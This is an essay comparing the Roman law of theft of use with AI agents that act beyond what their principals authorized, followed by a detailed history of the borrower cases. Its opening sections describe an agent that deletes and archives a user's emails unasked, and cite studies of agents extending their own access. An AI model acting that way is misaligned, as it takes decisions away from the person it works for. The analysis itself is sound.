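# Furtum usus and AI agents: Roman theft of use as a model for exceeding granted permissions

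## AI agents, their permissions and the Roman law of theft

*Furtum usus*, or theft of use, is the Roman law wrong of knowingly using another person's thing against the owner's will, without meaning to keep it. Later writers coined the name. The Roman jurists called it *furtum*, their word for theft, which covered much more than theft does in most modern law. The usual example is a borrower who knowingly puts a thing to a different use from the one the owner lent it for.

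AI agents can go wrong in a way that looks similar. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a file system or a web browser. The person who sets the task normally gives the agent this access willingly. If the agent then uses it for something the person never agreed to, the person has a complaint, even though nobody broke in or stole a password. How well the Roman rule fits that complaint depends on details of both the law and the agents, beginning with what it means for an agent to act.

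### How an agent acts through tools

A language model on its own produces text. It can write an itinerary, but Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that it cannot act directly on the world or respond to the changes its actions cause. Other software has to supply those abilities. A developer gives the model a list of tools, describing each tool and the form its inputs must take. The principal, the person who gives the agent its task and its access, states the task in ordinary language. The model then generates either a normal reply or a tool call, which is a structured text message an agent uses to make another program act.

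Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer's code or an Anthropic server carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, from which the model generates its next call. Sorting an inbox may take many such rounds. According to Anthropic, whether the model makes a given call depends on the user's request and the tool's description, so the principal's wording strongly influences which calls the model makes.

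The email server receives a request to delete a message, along with a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of the right to act. If the credential is valid and covers deletion, the server deletes the message. The server ordinarily does not receive the principal's instruction, so it cannot compare the request with that instruction.

### Permission and authorization

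*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has also archived some threads and deleted a few messages without asking her. Emily checks and finds that the archived threads were unimportant, the deleted emails were promotions, and she has lost nothing she wanted.

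Two different things were in play. Permission is what a system technically lets a credential do, and authorization is what the principal has agreed the agent may do, whatever the credential allows. For a mailbox the permission is easy to look up, because Google publishes a list for Gmail. One narrow grant lets a program send email on the user's behalf. Another lets an add-on view messages only while the add-on is running. The widest lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's email, and Google tells developers to request it only if their program needs to delete messages immediately and permanently. (Google's word for each of these grants is "scope". In what follows, scope means the limits of an authorization: which actions, on what, for how long and for what purpose.)

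Suppose Emily's agent holds the widest credential. Let *P* be the set of actions the credential allows:

*P* = {read, compose, send, archive, delete}

Let *S* be the set of actions on the mailbox to which Emily agreed. She asked for suggestions, which the agent can give her in its reply, so the only thing it has to do to the mailbox is read it:

*S* = {read}

An agent acts out of scope when it takes an action that is in *P* but not in *S*, written *P* \ *S*. Here that set contains composing, sending, archiving and deleting, and the agent did two of the four. The server normally refuses an action outside *P*. An agent that gets around the refusal by using a credential that nobody gave it has done something closer to ordinary theft than to the misuse of a loan.

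*P* is very often larger than *S*, and the gap alone does not mean that anyone has done wrong. Emily may have granted the wide credential because her email program offered no other. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes over-privilege, the standing condition of having too broad a credential, from drift, in which an agent extends its own access step by step while pursuing the user's goal. It also distinguishes drift from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Drift can occur without an attacker because the extra access only has to look useful to the agent. Each of the 648 samples in the paper's benchmark, which covers seven domains, offers the agent a choice between a permitted route that works but takes effort and an unauthorized shortcut.

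The two sets also differ in how finely they distinguish actions. A credential distinguishes operations such as read, send and delete, while an authorization can depend on the reason for an operation. Emily's request covers reading the inbox to find old newsletters but not reading it to learn what a colleague earns, though the tool calls may be identical. Strictly, then, the members of *S* are operations done for a purpose, and "read" in the formula above is shorthand.

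No one writes *S* down, either. In conventional software, administrators set the boundary in advance as a table of roles and rights. An agent gets its boundary from a sentence, which can be read in more than one way. *OverAct (2026)* studies agents that retrieve more private data than they were asked for. In one example, a user tells a banking agent to "check my balance". The paper counts as authorized only the tools that the user's literal words entail, and treats what the user would actually have wanted as a separate question. This makes violations easy to score, but the paper concedes that some of the excess would have been welcome.

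The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, allows a broader reading of instructions. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent has implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the carrier. If the principal set a limit of $100 and a 10 a.m. deadline, paying one carrier $95 when another charges $75 is probably still reasonable, but an agent who spends $150 may owe the principal the extra $50. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes a similar position on software agents, saying they should infer helpful steps but should not "invent new authority".

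The generous reading seems to better describe what people mean when they delegate, though it leaves more room for dispute. Both readings give the same result in Emily's case, because a request to suggest deletions does not entail deleting anything, and an assistant who understood the request would have known to wait for her answer.

This result holds even though nothing valuable went missing. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent oversteps whether or not harm follows, because the decision belonged to Emily and the agent took it from her. Harm still affects how much caution an action calls for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility within stated boundaries, and calls for stricter controls on actions that no one can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation. Permanently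 deleting a message therefore calls for more caution than archiving a thread, which Emily can restore.

### The jurists and their books

Roman law faced the same gap between what a person can do with a thing and what its owner agreed to, and jurists worked out the answer. Jurists were legal experts rather than judges or legislators. They advised on cases, taught and wrote, and some had the emperor's authority to give formal opinions. Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, lists such opinions among the sources of Roman law, along with statutes and the edicts of magistrates. If the authorized jurists agreed, their view had the force of law, but if they disagreed, a ruling of the emperor Hadrian let the judge follow whichever opinion he chose.

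Gaius probably lacked the emperor's authorization and made his name as a teacher. His textbook for beginners, *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, dates from about AD 161, which the Ames Foundation's chronology of Roman law places in the classical period. Modern scholars know the book largely because Barthold Niebuhr found a copy in a Verona library in 1816.

Nearly four centuries after Gaius, the emperor Justinian had the older law collected and organized. The largest resulting work was the Digest, fifty books of excerpts from the jurists, issued in AD 533. Each excerpt names its author, so readers can see how individual jurists argued particular cases. But the excerpts are a selection, because Justinian let his compilers choose among conflicting opinions. He told them not to decide by counting authors, since one lesser jurist might be right where many greater ones were wrong.

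In the same year Justinian issued a new textbook with the force of law, *The Institutes of Justinian*, which J. B. Moyle translated into English (fifth edition, 1913). In the preface, Justinian names three compilers, Tribonian, Theophilus and Dorotheus, and acknowledges a particular debt to "our Gaius". The passage on borrowers repeats Gaius's examples almost word for word. The agreement between the two textbooks is therefore good evidence that the rule lasted, but not that two authorities arrived at it independently.

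### Theft as a private wrong

Both textbooks deal with theft under the heading of obligations. Justinian defines an obligation as a legal bond that compels a person to perform some act. Gaius derives obligations from two main sources, contract and delict. A delict is a wrongful act that leaves the wrongdoer owing something to the victim, and Gaius's examples are theft, robbery, damage to property and outrage, which covered both assault and insult. A Roman thief was thus in a position rather like a debtor's, and the victim brought the lawsuit and collected the money.

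Under the Twelve Tables, the code of about 450 BC, a free man caught in the act of stealing was scourged, and the magistrate then handed him over to his victim. Gaius reports that later ages found this too severe, and that the praetor, the magistrate in charge of private lawsuits, replaced it with a payment of four times the value of the stolen thing. A thief not caught in the act owed double. Justinian adds that these payments were purely a penalty, and that the owner could separately claim the thing itself or its value. Some kinds of theft had also become crimes by the end of the Republic, in the first century BC, but the jurists still dealt mainly with the private action.

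This explains why consent is so prominent in the Roman discussion. A private action for theft concerns how one person dealt with another's property, and the outcome depends largely on the owner's will. An act that would be theft from an unwilling owner is not theft if the owner agreed to it, so the jurists had to work out exactly what the owner had agreed to. What the owner agreed to also distinguishes *P* from *S*.

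### The loan for use

The question arises most sharply with *commodatum*, a loan of a thing for an agreed use, after which the borrower returns the same thing. The loan must be free, since a loan for payment is hire. Justinian's *Institutes* contrast *commodatum* with *mutuum*, the loan of things such as wine, oil or money. A borrower of wine becomes its owner, may drink it, and gives back other wine of the same kind and quality, whereas a borrower of a horse never owns it and must return that same horse.

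Because the borrower uses the thing for free, Justinian requires him to take the greatest care of it. Looking after it as well as he looks after his own property is no defence if someone else could have been more diligent. He is not liable for fire or for accidents beyond his control, but he is liable if he chose to take the thing on a journey and lost it to robbers or in a shipwreck. This liability is contractual, and a careless borrower can incur it without dishonesty. Theft is a further, graver charge that requires knowledge.

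### The borrower and the agent

The comparison pairs the lender with the principal, the borrower with the agent, the lent thing with the access a credential gives, and the agreed use with the scope of the authorization. Someone who borrows a horse for a short ride has physical control of it and can ride it anywhere it will go. That control is his *P*, and the short ride is his *S*. Under Roman law, a borrower who knowingly went beyond the agreed use committed theft. The jurists' test for this can be reduced to five questions about ownership, handling, the owner's will, the user's knowledge and gain. Each question has a counterpart for an agent with a working credential, though the answers may differ.

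A loan for use is an imperfect model because it benefits the borrower, whereas an agent has its access in order to do the principal's work. The Roman contract of mandate, in which one person undertakes another's business at his request, looks closer on that point. Gaius considers a man who has a mandate to buy an estate for 100,000 sesterces and pays 150,000. The buyer has no claim against the principal, even if he offers to hand over the estate at the authorized price. Had he bought it for less than 100,000, he could have claimed what he spent, because the mandate was understood to include buying for less if possible, which amounts to implied authority.

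Mandate fits the task, but it is less useful for dealing with the agent's access. Under Gaius's remedies, a buyer who overspends bears the cost himself and must pay for what the principal loses when the commission goes unperformed. Emily's agent performed its commission and spent none of her money. She objects to what it did with a mailbox that she had opened to it for another purpose, and the Roman model for that complaint is the loan. Neither contract makes the agent a legal person. Riedl and Desai stress that a human agent consents to the role and can face financial or even criminal penalties for abusing it, whereas a software agent neither consents nor faces such penalties.

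Writers who apply Roman law to AI have mostly started with slavery. A Roman slave was property but could do business, often with a *peculium*, a fund set aside by the owner. Andrew Katz drew the parallel with trading software in 2008, in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites Katz and the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo for the parallel, *Operational Agency* (2026) starts from the same Roman rules, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance for AI agents. The peculium helps to settle who pays when an agent causes a loss, but not whether the agent overstepped what its principal had agreed to. The law on borrowers is relevant to that second question. No earlier work that compares an AI agent to a borrower has come to light, so the comparison here rests directly on the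 Roman texts.

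## The borrowed horse taken further than agreed

One of the earliest Roman opinions on borrowers comes from Marcus Junius Brutus, a jurist of the second century BC, who used to mention two men whom the courts had convicted of theft for misusing a borrowed working animal. One had led the animal to a place its owner had not agreed to, and the other had driven it farther than agreed. Brutus's own books have not survived, but Labeo, a jurist of the time of Augustus, repeated the two cases in a commentary on the Twelve Tables, and Gellius took them from Labeo in *Noctes Atticae* (translated in 1927).

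The Latin word for the animal is *iumentum*, which in Gellius's time, the second century AD, meant a pack animal. In *O tym, jak surowo według obyczajów przodków karano złodziei*, a commentary on Gellius's chapter, Tarwacka (2017) thinks Brutus more likely meant a whole team, a cart with the animal that drew it. In either case the owner had handed it over willingly, and the borrower's only fault was where he went or how far.

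Quintus Mucius Scaevola, who died in 82 BC, put the point as a general rule, quoted by Gellius, that covers depositaries as well as borrowers. A depositary, who has taken in a thing for safekeeping, commits theft if he uses it at all, and a borrower does if he uses it for a purpose other than the one he borrowed it for. Either man, with the horse in his stable, is able to ride it anywhere, so *P* is the same for both. But the depositary's *S*, what the owner agreed to, contains only looking after the horse, while the borrower's also contains the agreed ride.

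Valerius Maximus reports another conviction in *Book 8* of his collection of memorable deeds and sayings, compiled under the emperor Tiberius. A man borrowed a horse to ride to Aricia, a town on the Appian Way south-east of Rome, and rode on to a hill beyond it. The court condemned him for theft. Valerius gives no name or date, and he collected stories for their morals, so he is a poor witness to legal detail, but the case is very like Brutus's second one. He adds that people discussed the verdict a good deal, and he praises the rigour of an age that punished such small lapses, so he evidently expected his readers to find it severe.

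By about AD 161, when Gaius wrote his textbook, borrowers had become a standard example of how theft covers more than carrying things off. Gaius counts as theft any physical handling of another person's thing against the owner's will. In one of his cases, a man borrows silver plate, saying he will use it to entertain friends, and takes it away to the country. In another, a man borrows a horse for a ride and takes it far out of the neighbourhood. In a third, which Gaius attributes to "the old lawyers", the borrower takes the horse into battle. Battle exposes the horse to a danger its owner never accepted, but a long ride may not, and Gaius mentions no damage in any of these cases.

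The jurist Paul, writing in the early third century, repeats the rule in Justinian's *The Digest or Pandects* (translated in 1932). He holds that anyone who takes borrowed draught animals further than agreed, or who uses another's property against the owner's will, commits theft (Digest 47.2.40, numbered 47.2.41 in S. P. Scott's translation). Paul also wrote the definition on which most later discussion rests, that theft is the fraudulent handling of a thing for gain, whether of the thing itself, its use or its possession (Digest 47.2.1.3). Theft of possession covers, for instance, a debtor who takes back property he has pledged to a creditor, while theft of use covers the man who rode past Aricia.

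Paul and the other jurists applied the same reasoning beyond loans. A fuller or tailor who takes in clothes to clean or repair and then uses them is a thief, because he did not receive them for that purpose. A creditor who uses a thing he holds as a pledge is also a thief. Ulpian, a contemporary of Paul, describes a case in which one thief can sue another. A cleaner lends a customer's garment to a man called Titius, who then steals it. The cleaner can sue Titius for theft because he was responsible for the garment, and the customer can sue the cleaner because lending it out was itself a theft.

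### The five questions

These texts supply five questions to ask about any use of another person's thing:

1. Was it another's thing?
2. Did the user handle it?
3. Was the use against the owner's will?
4. Did the user know that?
5. Was it for gain?

The borrower of a horse never acquires ownership of it. According to the jurist Pomponius, in the book of Justinian's Digest that deals with loans, the lender keeps legal possession as well.

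The borrower also clearly handles the horse, since he is riding it. The jurists called this *contrectatio* and required some physical dealing with the thing, because wanting to steal is not enough to make someone a thief. The Scottish legal historian Geoffrey MacCormack argued in 1977 that they needed such a broad word partly to cover the borrower. He already holds the thing with the owner's consent, so a verb meaning "remove" would not describe what he does wrong.

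Paul explains at Digest 13.6.17.3 where the limits of a loan come from. Lending is a favour, so the lender may set the terms, but once he has lent the thing, he is bound too. A man who lends timbers to prop up a house, for example, cannot take them away while they are holding it up. The agreement on which the loan began therefore determines what counts as the owner's will, and a borrower does not become a thief because the owner later regrets lending.

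The lender also doesn't have to forbid each possible excess. Ulpian, discussing someone who takes away another man's slave, treats the master as forbidding the act even when he knows nothing of it, "that is to say, when he does not consent" (Digest 47.2.48.3). By the same reasoning, the lender of the horse didn't need to mention the hill beyond Aricia, because he had agreed only to a ride as far as Aricia.

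The rider had named the destination himself, so he could hardly claim not to know it. He also gained a longer ride on another man's horse. He is therefore a thief, though jurists did not always mention gain as a requirement. He would not be a thief if he honestly believed the owner would have agreed to the extra distance, since Gaius finds no theft without unlawful intention.

### The dispute over gain

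Mucius's rule, Gaius's textbook and Paul's own statement about draught animals all leave out gain. Justinian's *Institutes* defines theft in almost the same words as Paul but omits the phrase about gain. Masurius Sabinus, a leading jurist of the first century AD whom Gellius quotes in another chapter, also left gain out when he called a man a thief for touching another person's property when he should have judged that the owner was unwilling.

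One explanation is that the requirement was added later, either by jurists after Gaius or by Justinian's compilers, who would have inserted it into Paul's sentence three centuries after he wrote it. The compilers certainly altered other passages. Zimmermann, in *The Law of Obligations*, holds that they rewrote Gaius's account of a borrower's duty of care to centre it on fault. But if they thought gain essential enough to add to Paul's definition, it is odd that they left it out of the textbook they were preparing at the same time.

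The other explanation is that jurists had long assumed that theft required a motive of gain and often left it unstated. Sabinus does mention gain in a narrower rule that Gellius also preserves. Under that rule, a person who picks up a thing lying about is a thief if he takes it for gain, whether or not he knows whose it is. Gellius wrote some 350 years before the Digest, so its compilers cannot have added the mention of gain. Contardo Ferrini, an Italian historian of Roman law, suggested in 1902 that Sabinus needed it there because someone who picks up a lost purse may mean to return it, whereas someone who removes a thing from another's keeping has already shown a bad intention.

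Gaius himself gives the best evidence that gain mattered before Paul. In Digest 47.2.55.1, an excerpt from his commentary on the provincial edict, he writes that a borrower who lends the thing on to somebody else commits theft. He then answers the objection that such a borrower gains nothing. Being generous with another person's property, he argues, is itself a kind of profit, because the recipient then owes the borrower a favour. If the compilers did not tamper with this passage, Gaius already thought that a thief had to gain something, although he did not mention this to his students.

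Most likely, therefore, jurists first used gain to decide doubtful cases, such as finding, and gradually made it part of the general definition. This changed little for borrowers, since hardly anyone uses a borrowed thing beyond the agreement without getting some benefit, and Gaius counts even gratitude as a benefit. The requirement had more effect where a person acted from another motive. Paul holds that someone who breaks down a door to do an injury is not a thief, even if others then go in and carry off the contents.

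### What the extra miles cost

A thief caught in the act owed the fourfold penalty rather than the double, but jurists disagreed about how long the act lasted. Gaius lists four opinions, ranging from the strictest, that the thief must be caught in the moment of taking, to the loosest, that he can be caught at any time with the thing in his hands. He reports that most jurists required only that the thief still be at the place of the theft. Ulpian extended the time until the thief had brought the thing to where he meant to take it, and Justinian adopted that view.

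The jurists illustrate this with burglars and olive thieves rather than borrowers, but Ulpian's test fits a ride well enough. The borrower would owe fourfold if the owner's friends overtook him on the road beyond Aricia, while he was still on his way to the hill, and double if the owner learned of the trip only after the horse was back in its stable.

Ulpian states at Digest 47.2.50 pr. ("pr." marks the opening paragraph of a fragment) that the judge doubles or quadruples the "true price of the property itself", not the owner's loss. If the thing had lost value since the theft, the judge used its value at the time of the theft. If it had gained value, he used the highest value it had reached. The owner could also claim the thing or its value separately, so the jurist Julian, at Digest 47.6.2, describes the full liability of a thief not caught in the act as double the value as a penalty and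 the single value as recovery.

Suppose, then, that the horse was worth 1,000 sesterces throughout, and that the judge valued the whole horse.

| What happened | Penalty | Recovery of value | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not caught in the act, horse back with its owner | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Not caught in the act, horse dead | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Caught in the act, horse back with its owner | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
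| Caught in the act, horse dead | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Returning the horse ends only the owner's claim for its value. Gaius says the thief still owes the penalty after the owner gets the thing back, and Ulpian says a thief who repents and returns it is still a thief. In a case in Justinian's Digest, an owner and a thief were arguing in court over the weight of a stolen silver vase. The thief produced the vase to settle the question, and the owner took it from him on the spot. The judge still ordered the thief to pay double, and Ulpian thought the decision exactly right.

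A lender could instead sue on the loan, but he could not pursue both this action and the theft action to the end. According to the jurist Javolenus, at Digest 47.2.72 pr., bringing the theft action extinguished the loan action, and bringing the loan action first gave the borrower a defence against the theft action. If the horse died, the loan action was worth 1,000 sesterces, while the theft action plus the separate claim for recovery was worth 3,000. Some lenders must still have chosen the loan action, which did not require them to prove that a friend or neighbour had been dishonest.

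The figures in the table assume that a judge would double the value of the horse, but the surviving texts leave this open. The borrower had taken only some extra use, so a judge might have doubled the value of that use instead. If a day's hire was worth 5 sesterces and the borrower kept the horse one day too long, the penalty would be 10 sesterces rather than 2,000.

Roman jurists could put a value on use. At Digest 47.2.46.1, Ulpian discusses the theft of a slave whom one person owns and in whom another has a usufruct, the right to use a thing and take its profits. He gives each of them an action, the usufructuary for double his interest in the profits and the owner for double his interest in not losing the slave. Ulpian also held that a man who takes one measure of grain from a heap is liable only for the amount he carried away, whereas an earlier jurist, Ofilius, had held that he steals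 the whole heap.

The usufruct case is hard to apply to a loan, however. Ulpian separated the value of use from the value of ownership because the two rights belonged to different people, whereas a lender holds both. His general statement about the "true price of the property itself" also supports basing the penalty on the horse's full value. According to a recorded lecture from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, a person guilty of theft of use in early law always paid double the value of the thing. This reading has better support, but no surviving fragment about a borrower gives the sum he paid.

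### Accidents beyond the agreed route

A borrower became liable even for unavoidable accidents once he went beyond the agreed use. In Ulpian's example, at Digest 13.6.5.7, a man borrows a horse to take to his villa and takes it to war instead. If the horse dies there, the borrower bears the loss, though the owner would have borne it if he had lent the horse for the war.

Ulpian applies the same distinction to a lent slave who falls from a scaffold while plastering a wall. An older jurist had put that risk on the lender, but Ulpian agrees only if the slave was lent for work on a scaffold. If the slave was supposed to work on the ground and the borrower sent him up, the borrower must pay. Gaius states the principle more generally at Digest 44.7.1.4, holding the borrower liable even for the greater accidents if his own fault contributed to them.

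Zimmermann notes that the sources do not settle how closely the accident had to be connected to the misuse. He imagines a borrower who takes a horse to Rome without permission, where an earthquake injures it. The same earthquake would have struck the horse in the borrower's own pasture. If liability rests on fault, the borrower should not have to pay, because his fault made no difference. If a wrongdoer is liable for everything that follows from his wrong, as medieval canon lawyers later held, he should pay. Zimmermann also mentions a middle course, in which the borrower pays only if the misuse raised the risk of that particular accident. A borrower who took silver plate on a voyage would then pay if it was lost in a shipwreck, since it would have been safe at the dinner table, but not if it was struck by lightning, which can also strike a house.

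Later lawyers have had the same argument. In the English case of *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703), Chief Justice Holt said that a man who borrows a horse to ride west but rides north instead is liable for any accident on the northern journey, partly because the horse might have avoided it had he kept to the agreed route. The French and Italian civil codes make a borrower who exceeds his right of use liable for accidental loss. The German code does not cover this, and German lawyers still disagree about it.

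If a borrower knew he was exceeding the loan, the lender may have been able to avoid the problem by suing to recover stolen property instead of suing on the loan. Pomponius writes at Digest 13.1.16 that a borrower who commits theft by using the thing is liable to that action even if the thing perishes without malice or negligence on his part. Tryphoninus, another jurist, gives the reason older authorities had offered for thieves in general, which is that a thief should never have taken the thing and so is late in returning it from the first moment. On this view, the owner of Zimmermann's horse could recover its value whatever its chances of surviving in the pasture. But Parenti, in *Brief Considerations on Two Passages by Pomponius*, reports that this fragment and a related one have been harshly criticized and sometimes misunderstood, and tries to define the limits of the liability they impose.

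### Whether the jurists stretched theft too far

Two thousand sesterces is a heavy penalty for riding a borrowed horse a few extra miles, and Labeo introduced Brutus's cases as examples of how cruel and severe the old judgments on theft had been. Fritz Schulz went further and criticized the whole Roman concept of theft. In *Classical Roman Law* (1951) he called it "an artificial and unhappy creation of republican and classical jurisprudence". He argued that the jurists had extended theft so far beyond the natural meaning of the word, and to cases so unlike one another, that no abstract formula could define it accurately. In his view, later jurists made things worse by continuing the extension that Brutus and Mucius had begun.

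Part of the answer to Schulz is historical. Zimmermann explains that until near the end of the Republic a loan for use was a matter of friendship and had no contractual action of its own. A lender whose friend exceeded the agreed use had only the general remedies for wrongs, and theft was the obvious one here. Brutus therefore had no mild contractual claim to choose over the harsh penal one.

Sirks (2013), in *Furtum and manus/potestas*, goes further and questions whether the jurists stretched the concept of theft at all. He argues that theft was from the beginning an intrusion on someone's power, whether over property or over members of the household. That would explain why Gaius counts secretly removing a child from its father's control as theft, which makes little sense if theft is essentially a wrong against property. It would also make the rider who went past Aricia an ordinary thief,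 since he overrode the owner's control of the horse just as a horse thief does. However, Gaius presents carrying off as the familiar case and misuse as something he needs to add, and several of the derivations that Paul reports for the word *furtum* go back to verbs for carrying away. Paul also reports a derivation from a term for "black", and Roman etymologies are often guesswork, so Sirks may still be right about the origin of the wrong.

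Zimmermann's history explains how the rule began better than why it lasted. By Gaius's time a lender could sue on the loan, but Gaius, Paul and Justinian all still called the overstepping borrower a thief. Other texts suggest a retreat. Ulpian held that a man who got another's donkey to breed with his own mares was liable for theft only if he also intended to steal. Otherwise the owner had to bring a milder action based on the facts of the case. Ulpian gave the same answer to Modestinus, who had written from Dalmatia about stallions. The UNED lecture treats the stallion case as a clear theft of use that Ulpian chose not to punish as theft, and as part of a gradual move from theft towards contract. This counts against Schulz's view that the jurists only ever extended the concept.

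The best reason for keeping the rule is that the loan action may have given the owner nothing if the horse came back unharmed. In the older of its two forms, as Zimmermann quotes it, the judge had to ask whether the defendant had failed to return the thing, and if so to condemn him for its value. A borrower who brought the thing back damaged counted as not having returned it. But the man who rode past Aricia and brought the horse home in good condition had returned it, so an owner who sued under this form would get nothing. Under the newer form, the judge had more discretion because he could award whatever the borrower ought to give or do, but it is hard to see what loss he would have found if the horse was healthy. The theft action did not depend on loss. It gave the owner a remedy for the ride itself, which he had never agreed to, but the amount he recovered did not depend on the length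 of the ride.

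## The borrower who believed the owner would agree

A borrower who took a horse too far was a thief only if he knew that the owner would object. Gaius writes in his textbook (3.197) that putting a borrowed thing to another use is theft only if the borrower knows that he is acting against the owner's will, and that the owner would refuse permission if he heard of it. A borrower who believes that the owner would give permission is not a thief, because "there is no theft without unlawful intention". Justinian's *Institutes* keep both the exception and the reason for it.

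Ulpian makes the same point in Justinian's Digest (47.2.46.7). He asks how someone can be acting fraudulently if he thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the owner will consent. He concludes that only someone who knowingly takes a thing against the owner's will is a thief. The mistaken borrower acts against the owner's will but doesn't know it, so he is not a thief.

The exception for a borrower who believed the owner would agree may be later than the rule itself. The rule on borrowers that Quintus Mucius gave around 100 BC does not mention what the borrower believed. About 250 years later, in a commentary on Mucius, Pomponius cleared the borrower who did not think he was acting against the owner's will (Digest 47.2.77 pr.). Pomponius may have been correcting Mucius, or only spelling out what Mucius took for granted in a one-sentence rule.

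### What the lender said, meant and would have said

Roman consent had three layers, the outermost being what the lender said. Paul's rule about draught animals rests on this layer, since a borrower who takes the animals further than agreed becomes a thief.

The purpose of an arrangement limits what the holder may do with a thing, even when the parties haven't spelled out that limit. A fuller who wears a customer's clothes goes against that purpose, even if the customer never mentioned wearing them (Digest 47.2.83 pr.). Palmirski, writing in Polish on the loan for use, says that the borrower had to respect both the thing's purpose and the agreement, and that he committed theft of use if he went beyond the bounds the parties had set. Purpose can also permit uses that the agreement doesn't mention. Someone who lends a horse for a day's ride has presumably agreed to the rider stopping to water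 it, though neither of them mentioned water.

The last layer is what the owner would have said if the borrower had asked. Neither the words nor the purpose of a loan for a ride to Aricia covers riding on to the hill beyond, but the lender may be an old friend who has never minded such things.

The borrower escapes liability mainly because he believed the owner would agree, rather than because the owner would have agreed. Ulpian treats an owner who knows nothing of an act as forbidding it, so an owner does not consent merely by being easygoing. It is less clear what happens if the borrower expected a refusal and was wrong. Gaius requires him to know that the owner would refuse, and nobody can know that about an owner who would have agreed, so on that wording he is not a thief. He may still be one under Ulpian's remark about the uninformed owner. Neither jurist seems to have had this case in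 mind, though they did consider a borrower whose lender was already willing without the borrower knowing it.

### The borrower who expected a refusal

Suppose a man rides a borrowed horse off to the hill at dusk, hoping nobody will see him, while the horse's owner has just told his household that his friend may keep it as long as he likes. Pomponius thought the man commits theft. Ulpian, who reports this opinion at Digest 47.2.46.8, disagreed. He held that there is no theft if the owner is willing for the man to use the thing, even if the man doesn't know it. Gaius reports the same view.

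Ulpian does not give Pomponius's reasons, but they were probably that the rider behaved exactly as a thief would and that only luck separated him from one. Pomponius was also consistent in judging borrowers by their intentions, since he acquitted the one who meant no wrong and condemned the one who did.

Ulpian's position fits better with the idea that theft is a private wrong, since under Pomponius's rule an owner could collect double the value of his horse for a ride he was happy to allow. Under other passages in Justinian's Digest too, a bad intention alone does not make someone a thief. For example, a man who enters a room meaning to steal is not yet a thief, though the owner can take legal action against him for damage or violence if he forced his way in.

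Ulpian applies the same two conditions to abandoned goods. Someone who takes a thing its owner has abandoned does not steal it, even if he means to, because there is nobody to steal it from. Someone who takes a thing he wrongly thinks is abandoned is not a thief either. The jurist Celsus goes a little further. He has doubts about a taker who knew that the owner had thrown something away without meaning to give it up, but concludes that the taker is not a thief, since the owner threw it away of his own accord.

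For the borrower, the combinations of the owner's will and the borrower's belief produce these results:

| | Borrower believes the owner agrees or would agree | Borrower believes the owner objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner objects** | No theft, though the owner may have a claim on the loan | Theft |
| **Owner is willing** | No theft | No theft according to Gaius and Ulpian; theft according to Pomponius |

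### The slave who told his master

The disagreement mattered most when an owner set a trap. In a case Gaius discusses at 3.198, Titius urges another man's slave to steal from his master and bring him the goods. The slave tells his master, who lets him deliver the goods in order to catch Titius in the act. If the plan works, the master stands to collect the fourfold penalty.

According to the opinion that Gaius reports, the owner could recover nothing from Titius, even though Titius had planned a theft, tried to turn the slave against his master and ended up with the goods. The owner could not sue for theft, because Titius had not handled the goods against the owner's will. He could not bring the action for corrupting a slave either, because the slave had stayed honest.

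The reasoning about theft is open to question. The master was willing for the slave to deliver the goods, but he did not want Titius to have them. A lender who is glad for his friend to ride on has no such reservation. Paul drew a similar distinction, between putting up with a theft and agreeing to it, when he corrected Labeo at Digest 47.2.92. Labeo had held that someone who knows he is being robbed and does not prevent it cannot sue for theft. Paul replied that he can, whether or not he could have stopped the thief. Paul had in mind patrons who steal from their freedmen, and other people whose standing makes a victim too embarrassed to resist them to their faces.

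Paul's argument does not quite cover the master in the trap case, who did more than look on. The slave would not have delivered anything without his permission. But the master gave it to catch a thief, and it seems odd to call that consent to what the thief wanted.

Justinian settled the case on 1 August 530, in a ruling to Julian, the praetorian prefect, and retold it in the *Institutes* three years later. His two accounts differ slightly. In the *Institutes*, some earlier jurists allowed neither action and others only the action for theft, while in the ruling they also considered allowing both. Justinian dismissed these arguments as "quibbles" and gave the owner both actions.

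Justinian's explanation of the action for corruption is fairly clear. The attempt had not corrupted the slave, but Titius had meant to make him dishonest, and if Titius went unpunished he might try again with a slave less able to resist. Justinian's explanation of the action for theft is less clear. In Scott's translation in *The Civil Law*, a man who handles property against the owner's will is treated as a thief on account of his fraudulent act, although a theft "may not actually be committed". Justinian could have meant that a master who sets a trap remains unwilling, or that Titius's bad intention was enough to make him liable.

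If Justinian meant the latter, he had taken Pomponius's side against Ulpian. But he opens the same paragraph of the *Institutes* by repeating that a borrower who expects the owner to object is not a thief if the owner consents. He therefore probably made an exception for traps and left the general rule alone, so the man who rode off on a horse he was welcome to keep would still be innocent.

Gaius had already remarked, in a passage about searches for stolen goods (3.194), that no law can turn a man who is not a thief into one, any more than it can make a murderer of someone who has killed nobody. It can only make him pay as though he were a thief. Justinian treated Titius this way, making him liable for the attempted corruption just as if it had succeeded.

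### Foolish and convenient beliefs

A borrower who wants to keep the horse another day can easily persuade himself that the owner won't mind. If any sincere belief excuses him, the exception seems to favour people who think carelessly or in their own interest.

Masurius Sabinus had a stricter test. In the English translation of Gellius, he defines a thief as someone who "has reason to know" that the owner is unwilling. By that definition, a borrower who never considered the owner's wishes could be a thief.

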